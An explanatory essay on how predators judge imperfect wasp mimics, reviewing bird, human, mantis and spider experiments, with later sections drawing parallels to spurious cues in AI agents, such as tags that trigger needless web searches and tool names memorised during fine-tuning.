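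Suppose the bird could take a long look at an insect and know for certain whether it was a mimic or a wasp. With equal numbers of each, half the looks would lead to a meal worth 1, so a look is worth 0.5 on average. If the bird could find other food worth 0.6 in the same time, it should avoid wasp-like insects without inspecting them.

Chittka and Osorio suggest that a poor mimic could benefit in two ways. It might escape while the predator is still examining it, or the predator might follow a "safety first" policy and avoid everything that looks roughly like a wasp. To test the second idea, they propose offering birds bitter red prey, edible red-orange prey and edible blue prey. A bird with plenty of time should eat both edible kinds. A hurried bird should eat only the blue, even if this halves its intake. When they wrote, nobody had measured this trade-off between speed and accuracy in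 birds that hunt insects.

Chittka and Osorio also argue that if a bird learns what a category of insects has in common, it does not have to remember every species. Pigeons that had learned the shape of one oak leaf treated many different oak leaves alike, but could still tell them from the leaves of other trees. Similarly, a bird stung by a black-and-red bumblebee would do well to avoid a black, yellow and white one. But it would then also avoid harmless flies with the same general look. Chittka and Osorio predict that birds with different experiences will form different categories, and so will spare different mimics.

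In *Signal categorization by foraging animals depends on ecological diversity* (2019), Kikuchi, Dornhaus and colleagues tested when people accept the errors that come with a broad category. Students hunted virtual prey that varied in colour and shape. One trait identified good prey perfectly, while the other had only two values and was right 78% of the time. The loss from eating bad prey was twice the gain from eating good prey.

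When the reliable trait also had only two values, people used it almost exclusively. With four values they used it less, and with eight they relied more on the rough cue. They used the reliable trait more again when one good type and one bad type were much more common than the others, and most then attacked the common good type and left the rest.

The students could easily tell a star from a circle, but they could attack at most 18 prey during training, which is not many for learning what eight shapes mean. They may have used the rough cue to save effort, or because they never learned the better one.

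### Too few lessons

In *The perfection of mimicry* (2017), Sherratt and Peet-Paré used this lack of knowledge as a general explanation of poor mimicry, the *information limitation hypothesis*. A bird learns whether an insect is edible by attacking it. Once it avoids wasps, it may also stop attacking their mimics, and then it never finds out that it is avoiding edible insects it could recognize by their short antennae.

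In *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, McLean and Herberstein tested this hypothesis and three others on Australian ant mimics. The other three were that poor mimics make up for their looks by moving fast or constantly, that accuracy in one trait compensates for inaccuracy in another, and that accuracy in one trait makes accuracy in another harder to achieve. They recorded 160 walking paths and the body outlines of 304 specimens, then used a statistical classifier instead of live predators to sort the animals into ants and suitable prey.

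One version of the classifier was trained on ants, mimics and other arthropods. A second was trained without mimics, like a predator that has avoided them all. From walking paths, the first version recognised 74% of mimics as prey and the second only 56%. From outlines, the figures were 99% and 85% when seen from above, and 100% and 91% when seen from the side. The second version was safer in one way, because it mistook only 3% of ants for prey by their walk, compared with 47% for the first.

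Only the information limitation hypothesis received support, but it faced an easier test than the other three hypotheses. A classifier that has never seen a mimic could hardly be expected to recognise mimics better than one that has, and McLean and Herberstein call the result obvious in one sense. They found none of the correlations that the other hypotheses predict between the accuracy of a mimic's walk, its shape and its speed, but they could compare walk and shape in only 15 species, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

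Their simulation of a learning predator better shows when predators stay ignorant. The simulated predators learned to attack more than 70% of mimics when mimics made up a third of all prey, but 58% when mimics made up 5%. Rarity therefore protects mimics both by making attacks less worthwhile on average and by giving predators fewer chances to learn.

### Unable to tell, or no reason to

A bird may treat a hoverfly like a wasp because it can't tell them apart (*inability*), or because it can but gains nothing by acting on the difference (*lack of motive*). In an intermediate case, the bird sees the difference but hasn't learned what it means, and more experience would help.

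Changing the payoffs can show whether a bird ignores a flaw because it can't use it or because it has no reason to. In the worked example with equal numbers, making a meal worth 2 instead of 1 lowers the threshold for attacking from 0.8 to 0.67. A bird that sees the flaw and knows what it means should start attacking insects that have it and keep avoiding those that don't. For a bird that can't see the flaw, every insect has a 0.5 chance of being harmless, so it should still avoid them all. If a meal were worth more than 4, that bird would attack them all. To show that it can use the flaw, a bird must treat the two groups differently, not just become more willing to attack overall.

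Raising only the penalty can have the opposite effect. Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, had 30 people play a game in which they attacked or skipped blue and yellow patterns. Attacking a mimic gained a point, while attacking the model species lost a point and brought either a mild electric shock or a vibration. Compared with people who risked a vibration, those who risked a shock avoided less accurate mimics and took longer to attack the patterns most like the model species. They were not measurably better at avoiding the model species itself, which the two groups together avoided 93% of the time. The shock made them more cautious, so an experimenter who saw only that they spared more mimics might wrongly conclude that they had become worse at telling mimics from the model species.

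Doubling both the value of a meal and the harm of a sting leaves the threshold at 0.8, but it doubles the value of a long look from 0.5 to 1. If the alternative food is still worth 0.6, the long look is now the better choice. A bird that begins to distinguish mimics from wasps under these conditions was already able to do so.

Giving the observer more time is a useful test for the same reason. An observer that erred because it was hurried should improve when the prey stays in view for longer, while one whose eyes can't resolve the difference should not. But a bird may not use the extra time without a motive, so the test works best when telling the prey apart brings a worthwhile reward. Chittka and Osorio propose experiments that vary both the punishment and the time available. Even then, a bird that fails to discriminate might still do so if the stakes were higher.

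### What a reward leaves in place

The same distinction applies to trained systems as a matter of mathematics, although this does not establish how often it explains their failures. Suppose that an agent responds to some cue with a particular action with probability *q*. It earns an average reward of *R*₁ when it takes the action and *R*₀ when it does not. Its expected reward is

*qR*₁ + (1 − *q*)*R*₀

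and this changes with *q* at a rate of *R*₁ − *R*₀. Training that increases expected reward will therefore make the action rarer only if *R*₁ is lower than *R*₀. If a word in a request prompts an agent to make a needless tool call, and the call neither costs anything nor spoils the result, the two rewards are equal. The habit may still disappear as a side effect of other changes, but the reward does nothing to remove it.

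A very small penalty may not be enough to change a habit either. In *From Cues to Signals* (Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues, 2014), digital predators evolved by mutation and selection in a simulated world where half of all newborn prey were poisonous. Eating poisonous prey reduced a predator's stored resources, and the researchers varied the size of the loss, with 30 runs at each level. Below a poison level of 0.2, the predators seldom evolved to avoid poisonous prey, while above it they nearly always did. Lehmann and colleagues think that discrimination would have helped even at the lower levels, but that selection was too weak to produce it in about 4,200 generations. The predators were evolving programs, not trained networks, so the threshold doesn't carry over to AI training, and the parallel is only that a habit can outlast a weak penalty.

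A bird may notice a flaw in an insect's mimicry but have no reason to act on it. This can be easier to detect in a classifier that reports probabilities. If it gives insects with the flaw a 0.75 chance of being harmless and insects without it 0.33, it has registered the difference, even though both values fall below a threshold of 0.8 and lead to the same action. If it gives both groups the same probability, it may be unable to detect the flaw, or its training may never have rewarded it for doing so.

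The penalty for an error in training may also differ from the loss it causes in real use. Suppose developers train a system to approve or reject payments, and approving a fraudulent payment loses as much reward as approving a genuine one gains. The best policy in training is to approve any payment that is more than 50% likely to be genuine. If a fraud in real use costs four times what a genuine payment brings in, the threshold should be 80%. The system will then wrongly approve a payment with a 75% chance of being genuine, even if it has detected every suspicious detail and estimated the odds correctly. Its designer can raise the threshold if the system reports reliable probabilities, but a system that has learned only which action to take may need retraining with the right costs.

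## Experiments that reveal which cues birds use

A bird's behaviour is the only evidence of which cues it relied on when it left a hoverfly alone. Researchers can show the bird many natural insects and look for the features that best predict its responses, or they can change the features and see whether the responses change. Biologists have used both approaches with wasps and hoverflies, and the results only partly agree.

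### Pigeons as judges of hoverflies

In Britain, the hoverflies that look most like wasps to people are rare, while much cruder mimics are common. *The Hoverflies*, Grewcock's doctoral thesis (1992), considered one possible explanation, that people and birds judge likeness differently. *Imperfect Mimicry* (Dittrich, Gilbert and colleagues, 1993) tested this on 12 retired racing pigeons. Each pigeon saw slides of single insects on a plain blue background, shown on a key it could peck.

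One group of pigeons got food for pecking at pictures of wasps, and another for pecking at pictures of flies that don't look like wasps. For a third group, the researchers chose the rewarded pictures at random, half of them wasps and half flies, so a pigeon could succeed only by memorising individual pictures. The first two groups learned within two sessions, but the third never did. The successful pigeons must therefore have used features that many of the insects shared.

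The researchers then showed the pigeons new pictures, including some of 11 species of wasp-like hoverfly. Pigeons rewarded for wasps pecked more than 55 times at a wasp and fewer than 5 times at an unfamiliar ordinary fly. Most hoverflies drew 40 to 50 pecks, and the least wasp-like drew 10 to 30. The pigeons rewarded for flies produced nearly the reverse ranking (a rank correlation of −0.88).

The pigeons' ranking broadly matched human judgement, except for the two most common hoverflies. *Syrphus ribesii* and *Episyrphus balteatus* look like poor mimics to people, but the pigeons ranked each as the most wasp-like hoverfly in its set of pictures. *Episyrphus* was in a set of field photographs, in which size, posture and background varied. The pigeons still told wasps from flies in these photographs and ranked the hoverflies much as before, so they can't have relied on size or posture alone.

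Dittrich and colleagues compared the pigeons' responses with a physical measure of likeness, similar to one that Grewcock had developed. Software laid each hoverfly's abdomen over a wasp's and scored how well the colours matched, pixel by pixel. The relationship was S-shaped. For the pigeons rewarded for wasps, the fitted curve gives a hoverfly with a 30% match a mimicry score of about 14 out of 100, and one with a 45% match a score of about 78. A small improvement in a middling match could therefore benefit a mimic greatly. The researchers added four points that they had not measured to shape the bottom of the curve, so the data support the lower bend less well than the rest.

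The use of photographs is a possible weakness of this experiment, because colour film reproduces colours for human eyes and leaves out ultraviolet. Green, Gentle and colleagues (1999), in *Conditioning pigeons to discriminate naturally lit insect specimens*, instead showed pigeons pinned insects in daylight, behind a key that let ultraviolet through. Three of the five birds learned to tell wasps from flies, and all three pecked at four hoverfly species at rates between those for wasps and flies. *Scaeva pyrastri* was the least wasp-like of the four, as it had been in the photographs.

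Three birds is a small sample, and the hoverflies had their wings spread while the wasps and flies had theirs folded. The unfamiliar posture can't explain why some hoverflies seemed more wasp-like than others, but it may have contributed to the birds' middling response to all of them.

### A reverse-engineered predator

The pecks measure how wasp-like each hoverfly seemed to the pigeons, but they don't identify the features responsible. To find these, Bain, Rashed and colleagues (2007), in *The key mimetic features of hoverflies through avian eyes*, built a "reverse-engineered predator", a program to reproduce the pigeons' pecks. They measured 17 features of the insects in the original pictures, including antenna length, head width, the number of stripes and coloured patches, the colour of the markings, and how broadly the abdomen joined the thorax.

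A small neural network received some of these measurements and learned to tell wasps from ordinary flies in 80 pictures, much as the pigeons had. The researchers then tested it on 163 new pictures, including all the hoverflies. For each picture, the network estimated the probability that the insect was a wasp, and an adjustable formula turned that probability into a predicted number of pecks. The researchers averaged the predictions for each of 13 groups (wasps, ordinary flies and the 11 hoverfly species) and compared them with the pigeons' averages.

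A *genetic algorithm*, a search method modelled on natural selection, chose which features to use. It kept a population of 200 candidate solutions, each of which specified a set of features, the structure of the network and the settings of the formula. Over many generations it combined parts of the candidates to look for better ones, which it scored by

fitness = −*SSE* − *ω* × (number of features used)

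Here *SSE* is the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed pecks over the 13 groups, and *ω* is a penalty for each feature. If *ω* is 100, an extra feature is worth including only if it reduces the squared error by more than 100, for example by correcting an error of 11 pecks on one species. If *ω* is 1, correcting an error of 2 pecks is enough. Bain and colleagues added the penalty because animals can process only a limited amount of information. They tried penalties of 1, 10 and 100, with 50 runs at each.

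With the lowest charge, the predictions accounted for 93% of the variation in the average pecks of pigeons rewarded for wasps (*R*² = 0.93) and 89% for pigeons rewarded for flies. With the highest charge, the figures were 94% and 79%. A few features were therefore enough to predict most of this variation.

The program needed different features for the two groups of pigeons. To match the pigeons rewarded for wasps, it most often kept the number of stripes, the number of patches, the colour of the markings and the variation in redness across the abdomen. To match the pigeons rewarded for flies, it again often kept the colour of the markings and the variation in redness, but antenna length, head width and the join between abdomen and thorax became much more important.

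Both groups had to separate wasps from flies, and only the reward differed. Bain and colleagues suggest that pigeons learn more easily to associate a reward with the presence of a feature than with its absence. For a pigeon rewarded for flies, "peck when the head is wide" may be an easier rule than "peck when there are no stripes". If so, the cues that a pigeon uses to tell wasps from flies depend on how researchers trained it.

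Early training can also affect which cues people use later. In a second version of their online game, Taylor, Warrin and colleagues gave some players ten practice pictures that showed only an insect's outline, its size or its abdomen. All players then saw complete insects. Those who had seen complete insects from the start did best, followed by those who had practised on outlines, then abdomens, then size.

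The groups shown restricted pictures also had less chance to learn the useful cues. But if lack of practice were the only problem, they should have done no worse on complete insects than the other group did on its first ten pictures, and they did worse. They seem to have carried over a way of looking that no longer suited the task. The evidence is modest because the game had only 114 players and its comparison group came from the earlier version.

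### What a close fit can hide

The high *R*² values come from the same 13 averages that the genetic algorithm used to fit the program. With so few averages, and freedom to adjust the features, the network and the formula, a close match is weaker evidence than it seems. Bain and colleagues therefore left out one group at a time, fitted the program to the others and predicted the pecks for the missing one. *R*² fell to 0.30, or to 0.56 if they disregarded *Helophilus pendulus*, a hoverfly for which they had only one picture.

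They had more success with *Episyrphus balteatus*, which they had not used to build the program. The program predicted from measurements of nine specimens that both groups of pigeons would find it more wasp-like than any of the other 11 hoverflies. The pigeons had indeed treated it as very wasp-like in the field photographs. Its antennae are clearly those of a fly, but the colour and contrast of its markings are closer to a wasp's, and these outweighed the antennae. This would explain how a mimic that looks poor to people can still convince birds.

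A larger problem, raised by Taylor, Warrin and colleagues, is that features of real insects tend to occur together. Wasps have stripes, strong contrast and long antennae, so a program might predict a pigeon's pecks from the stripes when the pigeon was responding to the contrast. The penalty for each feature makes this worse. If two features carry much the same information, the program can reduce its penalty by dropping one, even if the pigeon used both.

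The program could also choose only from the 17 features the researchers had measured. They recorded lengths as proportions of the body, for example, so the insect's actual size was not included. If a pigeon relied on an unmeasured feature, the program would instead select the measured feature most closely correlated with it.

The difference between the two groups of pigeons may also be less certain than its high statistical significance suggests. The test was based on how often each feature survived in repeated runs of the program, so more runs can make the difference look more certain without adding any birds. The 12 pigeons were split among three groups, so the habits of one or two birds could account for part of the difference.

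A *counterfactual test* avoids many of these problems. It compares an observer's behaviour on two cases that differ in only one cue, such as two insects identical except for colour. If the behaviour changes, the cue caused the change, even if that cue usually occurs with others in nature.

### Printing insects that do not exist

Few pairs of real insects differ in only one trait. Christopher Taylor, the biologist who led the 3D-printing study, says in Popular Science's *Flies disguised as wasps can’t fool birds* that experimenters using real insects are "restricted to only what's in nature". The usual alternative has been crude artificial prey, such as coloured squares. With printed insects, Taylor and colleagues could alter realistic prey in small, measured steps.

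The researchers photographed each specimen from 36 angles. Software built a three-dimensional shape from the specimen's outlines in the photographs, then projected the colours onto it. To morph a fly into a wasp, the researchers fitted the same template to both, so that each point on the fly corresponded to a point on the wasp. They could then move the whole surface a quarter, a half or three quarters of the way from fly to wasp. Size and colour needed only an average of the two insects' values, weighted by how far the new insect lay towards the wasp.

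The researchers averaged each point's distance from the edge of its colour patch, because simply blending the two patterns would have blurred the markings. Distances inside black areas counted as positive and those inside yellow areas as negative. Suppose a point lies 2 units inside a black area on the fly and 1 unit inside a yellow area on the wasp, so it scores +2 and −1. In the halfway insect the average is +0.5, so the point is black. In an insect three quarters of the way to the wasp, the weighted average is −0.25, so the point is yellow. Every mimic therefore has crisp markings, with edges that shift gradually from one insect to the next.

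The printer could not make transparent wings, so all the wings were grey. Real legs and antennae were too fine to print, so the researchers used thicker, simplified ones.

### Great tits and near-perfect mimics

The researchers tested wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge. Each feeding station held a board of small dishes with opaque lids, and the insect printed on each lid was the only clue to the dish's contents. During training, dishes marked with a fly contained a mealworm, and dishes marked with a common wasp were empty. On the first day the birds showed no preference, and fly dishes made up 47% of the first 15 they opened at each station. By the last three days of the three-week training, the figure was 88%.

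In the test, each board had 49 dishes. Seventeen carried the wasp and were empty, ten carried the familiar fly, and the other 22 carried new insects with a mealworm underneath. The new insects came from three series that all ended at the common wasp. One began with a fly that doesn't mimic wasps, another with a moderately good mimic, and the third with a very good mimic. The birds could open any dish at any time, so the researchers treated an insect as better protected the later the birds opened its dish.

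From the start, the birds opened the least wasp-like insects first. After about ten days, they were opening the wasps significantly later than every kind of mimic, including those that were three quarters wasp. To people, these three-quarter mimics look considerably more like a wasp than any living hoverfly does. The birds opened them later than mimics that were half wasp or less, even though all the mimics hid the same reward. The 3,071 presentations came from only three feeding stations, where ten tagged birds and an unknown number of untagged ones fed repeatedly.

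The conditions favoured the birds, which had weeks to practise and could compare motionless insects side by side. Opening an empty dish wasted only a moment, whereas attacking a real wasp could get them stung. The experiment shows that great tits can detect very small differences, but it doesn't show that they would act on them in the wild, where Taylor and colleagues think the birds may lack the motive.

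A bird might also learn to sort plastic insects in a way that doesn't carry over to real ones. To check this, the researchers trained birds on printed flies and wasps, then replaced half of the prints with dead specimens of the same species. The birds opened the printed flies first, then the real flies, and left the printed and real wasps until last. They could evidently tell a printed fly from a real one, but still applied what they had learned from the prints to the real insects.

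The birds' success with real insects doesn't mean that they used exactly the same cues on the insects as on the prints. A bird might have recognised the real flies by their colour and ignored finer details it had used on the prints. The test lasted only five days, so the birds had little time to learn about the specimens from scratch.

### A second wasp to avoid

Birds meet several stinging species, and a mimic that slightly resembles two of them might be safer than one that resembles only one to the same degree. To test this idea, Taylor and colleagues created a series of intermediate forms between the common wasp and the solitary wasp *Argogorytes mystaceus*, and extended it beyond both species by exaggerating the differences between them.

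On a scale with the solitary wasp at 0 and the common wasp at 100, a mimic at 50 is 50 points from each. A mimic at 150 is also 50 points from the common wasp, but 150 from the solitary wasp. If resemblance to the two species adds up, birds that have learned to avoid both should avoid the mimic at 50 more than the one at 150. Three feeding stations had empty dishes under both wasps, and three had empty dishes under only the common wasp.

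The mimics in the middle got no extra protection. Protection depended on the distance to the nearest wasp with an empty dish, and fell as that distance grew. Adding the second wasp did put more of the mimics close to one wasp or the other, so they differed less in how well they were protected. In nature this could weaken the pressure on a mimic to improve. The experiment didn't test birds that have learned about different wasps in different places or seasons, and a mimic that resembles two wasps might still do well against those birds.

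The birds were less selective in this experiment than in the previous one. After the new mimics appeared in the earlier test, the birds became better at telling them from wasps over about ten days. This time, their preference for the familiar fly weakened over the same period. They even distinguished less between that fly and the common wasp, although both experiments included these two.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the new task was so difficult that the birds had less reason to try. All the new mimics came from two wasps, so they probably had less variation in useful features such as the narrow waist and long antennae. The researchers ran the experiments in different winters with partly different birds, so the comparison is indirect. But if the suggestion is right, how strongly a bird responds to the difference between two insects depends partly on what other insects are around.

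### Colour, size, pattern and shape

In the experiments with wild birds, all the traits changed together, so the results can't show which ones mattered. A *factorial experiment* varies several cues independently so that researchers can measure their separate and joint effects. Taylor and colleagues ran a partial factorial experiment with newly hatched chicks, using insects whose colour, size, pattern and shape could each match a fly's, match a wasp's or be halfway between.

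Three versions of each of four traits would make 81 combinations. To keep the number manageable, the researchers never put a fly-like trait and a halfway trait in the same insect. Fly-like and wasp-like traits give 16 combinations, and halfway and wasp-like traits give another 16. The complete wasp belongs to both sets, which leaves 31 different insects.

The chicks first learned to choose a dish with a fly over a dish with a wasp. The fly dish hid a mealworm, and the wasp dish hid nothing. The researchers excluded 12 chicks that never reached the threshold of choosing the fly in at least 13 of 16 trials. The other 30 then met the insects one at a time. These chicks opened every dish, so the researchers measured how long they hesitated. The median time to the first peck was 0.86 seconds for the fly and 1.28 seconds for the wasp.

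The more wasp-like an insect's colour, the longer the chicks hesitated. The researchers compared many statistical models of the hesitation times, and the five best all included colour. Four included size, although the fly was only 2 millimetres longer than the wasp. Pattern and shape had weaker effects. In one of the five models, size mattered only when the colour was at least halfway to a wasp's. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether the chicks added up the cues or looked at size only when the colour made them unsure.

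The prominence of colour fits the blue tits' reliance on it, but the weak effect of shape seems to conflict with other results. Shape was the most useful trait for people in the online game, and the program that imitated pigeons rewarded for flies often kept antennae and head width. The chicks, too, had found their food under flies.

The observers may have relied on different cues partly because they were shown different insects. The chicks had to tell a wasp from a fly that doesn't mimic wasps, so colour was a good guide. The people saw only wasp-like hoverflies and stinging insects, whose colours and sizes overlapped so much that neither helped much. The pigeons saw a wider range of hoverflies, including one with almost white markings. Taylor, Warrin and colleagues think this is probably why colour predicted the pigeons' responses but was of little use to people.

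Overshadowing by colour can't explain why people failed to use the abdominal patterns, which separated wasps from hoverflies almost perfectly. People did no better than guessing even when they saw only the patterns. Taylor, Warrin and colleagues think half a second may have been too short for people to make sense of a pattern.

The chicks' results also do not separate how much attention they paid to a trait from how much that trait differed between this particular fly and the wasp. If the fly's shape had differed more from the wasp's, shape might have seemed more important. The ranking of colour, size, pattern and shape therefore applies to chicks that had learned to tell these two insects apart, and another pair could produce a different order.

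### Mantises and spiders

Praying mantises, jumping spiders and crab spiders also prey on hoverflies, and Taylor and colleagues tested them with the series from the non-mimetic fly to the common wasp. These predators were hard to train with food, so the researchers made the wasp unpleasant by prodding them with a printed wasp on the end of a rod. In the tests, the printed insects hung from a moving line, and the researchers timed the mantises' attacks. The spiders seldom attacked, so the researchers counted their aggressive or interested behaviour, such as approaching the printed insect.

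| Predator | Wasp-likeness at which a mimic was as well protected as the wasp |
|---|---|
| Great tits | More than 75% |
| Jumping spiders | 75% |
| Praying mantises | 50% |
| Crab spiders | About 50%, with a less clear trend |

Eyesight may explain some of the differences. Mantises have limited colour vision, while jumping spiders see colour better and have very sharp sight. But predators that see the same details may still act differently if some are more cautious than others. The punishments also differed. Great tits that chose a wasp just missed a meal, while mantises and spiders got a prod. This gave the mantises and spiders more reason to spare a crude mimic.

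"As well protected as the wasp" means that the researchers found no significant difference. The eight mantises provided only 40 presentations, eight for each kind of insect, compared with more than 3,000 for the great tits. With more mantises, the researchers might have found that the halfway insect was slightly less safe than the wasp. The sharp rise in protection between the insect that was a quarter wasp and the one that was half wasp is better evidence that mantises accept a rough likeness.

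The comparison among the invertebrates is somewhat fairer, because all three kinds received the same sort of punishment. Even so, the halfway insect was as safe as a wasp from mantises and apparently from crab spiders, but not from jumping spiders. A hoverfly that lives mainly among mantises could therefore remain a crude mimic with little added risk, while one hunted by birds with the time and motive to look closely would still benefit from being a better mimic.

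## Which cues AI agents act on

A classifier's reliance on grass to recognise cows shows up as a wrong label when the cow is on a beach. An agent, however, makes many choices before it answers, such as which tool to call or which button to press, and a shortcut feature can affect any of them without making the answer wrong. For example, an agent that searches the web in the middle of a simple sum can ignore what it finds and still add correctly. A test that marks only final answers would miss this habit.

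### A tag that triggers a web search

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a habit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model by current standards. The model could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, for which searching usually helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code usually helps. In each training run, they attached an irrelevant tag to all the questions of one kind and none of the other.

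Three of the tags related to search: a fake source line that mentioned a web index, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between special markers, as is common in systems that look up documents. Three others suggested programming: the header of a notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script, and the word "code" in brackets.

The agent learned by reinforcement learning, which makes choices that lead to a reward more likely. It attempted each question eight times and earned 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, whichever tools it used. After 30 rounds of training, Yang and colleagues gave it new questions in pairs, once with the tag and once without, and calculated

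cue effect = tool-call rate with the cue − tool-call rate without it

This is a counterfactual test, but Yang and colleagues call the habit spurious only if using the tool gives no better chance of a correct answer than not using it. Otherwise, the tag might just be a helpful reminder to use the tool.

The web-index line, which the agent had seen only on factual questions, had the largest effect. On school-level mathematics problems, the agent searched the web 40.1% of the time with the line and 0.9% without it, an increase of 39.2 points. On harder problems like those in its training, the increase was 19.9 points. The other two search tags raised the search rate by 7.7 to 21.7 points. In the model before training, and in agents trained without tags, the same tags raised it by at most 1.8 points, so their wording alone did not trigger the searches.

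The web-index line lowered accuracy on the school-level problems only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so the change was barely visible in the answers. The answer-format instruction lowered it by 11.8 points, from 93.4% to 81.6%, but searches rose by only 9.5 points, so needless searching can't explain the whole drop. The instruction may have disrupted the agent's work in some other way.

The code tags had almost no effect. After the agent trained with them on mathematics problems, adding a tag to factual questions changed its rate of Python calls by between −0.3 and +5.2 points. Even the 5.2-point increase is weak evidence of an effect from training, because the same tag added 4.1 points in an agent that had trained without it.

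### Does competence come first?

The agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent forms a shortcut only for a tool it has already learned to use reliably. If so, agents may become more vulnerable to such cues as they become more capable.

Another possibility was that the code tags were poor cues, so the researchers swapped the tags, putting code tags on factual questions and search tags on mathematics problems. The table gives the range of cue effects in each arrangement, in percentage points. These are effects on needless searches in mathematics for agents that trained with tagged factual questions, and on Python calls in factual questions for the others.

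| Questions that carried the tag in training | Search tags | Code tags |
|---|---|---|
| Factual (accuracy rose) | +7.7 to +39.2 | 0.0 to +3.5 |
| Mathematics (accuracy stayed flat) | −1.2 to +2.2 | −0.3 to +5.2 |

The top row is good evidence that a tag's meaning matters. The agent learned to search in both cases, but only the tags related to searching became strong triggers. The language model's earlier training data presumably included similar phrases near searches and citations, which may have made the connection easier to learn. The rats that fell ill and then avoided a flavour but not a colour are only a suggestive parallel.

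The evidence about competence is weaker. It comes mainly from comparing search tags on factual questions with code tags on mathematics problems, and the two setups differ in tool, tags and question type as well as in how much the agent learned. The agents learned only one task well, so anything peculiar to web searches could produce the same pattern. Yang and colleagues ran each condition once, on one AI model, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance. They also tracked accuracy throughout training but reported the cue effects only for the finished agents, so their results can't show whether a shortcut developed alongside the skill or after it.

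Whether a tag becomes a trigger may depend on how much its tool raises the reward rather than on how well the agent can use the tool. The training method compares eight attempts at each question and reinforces those that score above the average. On factual questions, attempts that included a search probably succeeded more often, so training reinforced searching while the tag was present. On mathematics problems, running code seems to have brought little improvement, so there was little to reinforce. If so, an agent that already searched perfectly before training would learn almost nothing about the tag, much as an animal under the Rescorla-Wagner rule learns nothing from an outcome it fully expects. Training such an agent would help show whether reward improvement or competence matters. Another test would be to train the original agent on mathematics problems where code makes a large difference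 and check whether the code tags become triggers.

Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the answer-format instruction went with factual questions. When all the training questions with the instruction were factual, the instruction added 21.7 points to searches on the harder mathematics problems. It added 12.1 points when 90% were factual, 11.7 at 80%, and nothing at 70%. More than half the effect therefore remained when a fifth of the questions with the instruction were counterexamples, which would not happen in a fully trained linear learner. The drop to zero at 70% looks like a threshold, but with one run at each level it could also be a gradual decline obscured by chance variation.

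### A price for needless calls

Yang and colleagues removed the habit by making it costly. They changed the reward to

reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 for each unnecessary tool call

A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each call was necessary, given the question, the tool and the agent's input to it. Its instructions defined a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without using the tool at some point. Double-checking and trivial arithmetic did not count, and neither did a sensible-looking search query if the question needed no search.

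With this reward, the search tags increased needless searches by at most 0.3 points. Accuracy on the tagged mathematics problems was also higher than after ordinary training, for all three tags and both sets of problems. Yang and colleagues did not change the tags, so a developer could use the same reward without knowing in advance which cues an agent might pick up.

However, the results they report for this reward come from mathematics problems where no search was needed, so an agent that had stopped searching entirely would have passed. A full test would also check that the agent still searches when a factual question requires it.

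Whether useful searches still raise expected reward depends partly on the judge's accuracy. On the factual test questions, accuracy was about 25% before training and 55% after training without tags. If searching accounts for that gain, a search adds about 0.3 to expected reward. The penalty is 0.5, so searching is still worthwhile as long as the judge wrongly objects to fewer than 60% of useful searches. An accurate judge would stay well below that rate. But a small model may have to look up facts that a larger one remembers, and the judge's instructions do not specify how much a "competent model" knows.

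### New names for familiar tools

An agent can also use a tool's name as a shortcut feature. Many developers train agents to imitate records of a stronger AI model at work, a method called *trajectory-based supervised fine-tuning*. An agent trained this way might learn what each tool does, or only which words to write in which situation. It would earn the same score either way as long as the tools' names stayed the same.

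Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, separated an action's name from its function by renaming the actions in 16 test environments, including a simulated household, an online shop and several databases. One version replaced the names with synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and the other used meaningless symbols. Each action did the same thing as before, and the agent's instructions listed each new name with a description of what the action did.

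In the online shop, AgentLM-70B, which was trained on such records, scored 50.2 with the original names, 2.3 with synonyms and 0 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which the researchers had not trained on them, scored 46.0, 56.4 and 50.5, so the new names were not much harder to use in themselves.

A fairer comparison uses the same AI model before and after training. Gu and colleagues trained four models on records from a second collection of environments, with these success rates in the simulated household:

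| AI model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, before training | 7.5% | 7% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, after training | 30.5% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B, before training | 22.5% | 25% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 12B, after training | 46% | 31.5% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B, before training | 46% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B, after training | 51% | 36.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3 14B, before training | 50.5% | 49% | 45% |
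| Qwen3 14B, after training | 55% | 44% | 36% |

Training raised every model's score with the original names and lowered it with symbols, though the drop was tiny for the smallest model. The two Qwen models also scored lower with synonyms. Before training, these models could evidently read a description and use an unfamiliar name, and training made them worse at it.

In one run, after "go to" had been renamed "navigate to", a trained agent wrote "go to desk 1". The environment returned an error with the correct name, but the agent then wrote "go to drawer 1". Another trained agent kept writing "click" after a similar correction. Models without this training almost never used the old names in the household or shop environments.

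In other environments, training taught the models more than names. Training raised Gemma 3 12B's score in a simulated science laboratory from 38.7 to 84.7. With symbols, the trained model scored 50.6, well above the 29.7 it scored with symbols before training. In the second collection's version of the online shop, training raised Qwen3 14B's score from 9.6 to 88.9, and the trained model scored 81.8 with symbols.

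A model's score can collapse after renaming even if the model has not memorised the names. GPT-5-mini, which Gu and colleagues did not train, fell from 36.2 to 1.3 in the first online shop when symbols replaced the names, although synonyms hardly affected its score. The comparisons before and after training are stronger evidence because they show what the training changed.

Gu and colleagues also gave agents a choice between the old name and a synonym, both of which worked. They counted how often an agent used each name in each task, and combined the tasks into a measure called *interface reliance*:

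interface reliance = geometric mean over tasks of (uses of old name + 1) / (uses of new name + 1)

If an agent uses the old name nine times and the new one once in a task, adding one to each count gives a ratio of 10/2, or 5. If it uses each name four times in another task, the ratio is 1. The geometric mean of the two ratios is about 2.2. An agent with no preference would score 1. The researchers ran every task twice, swapping the order in which the instructions listed the names, in case agents preferred whichever came first.

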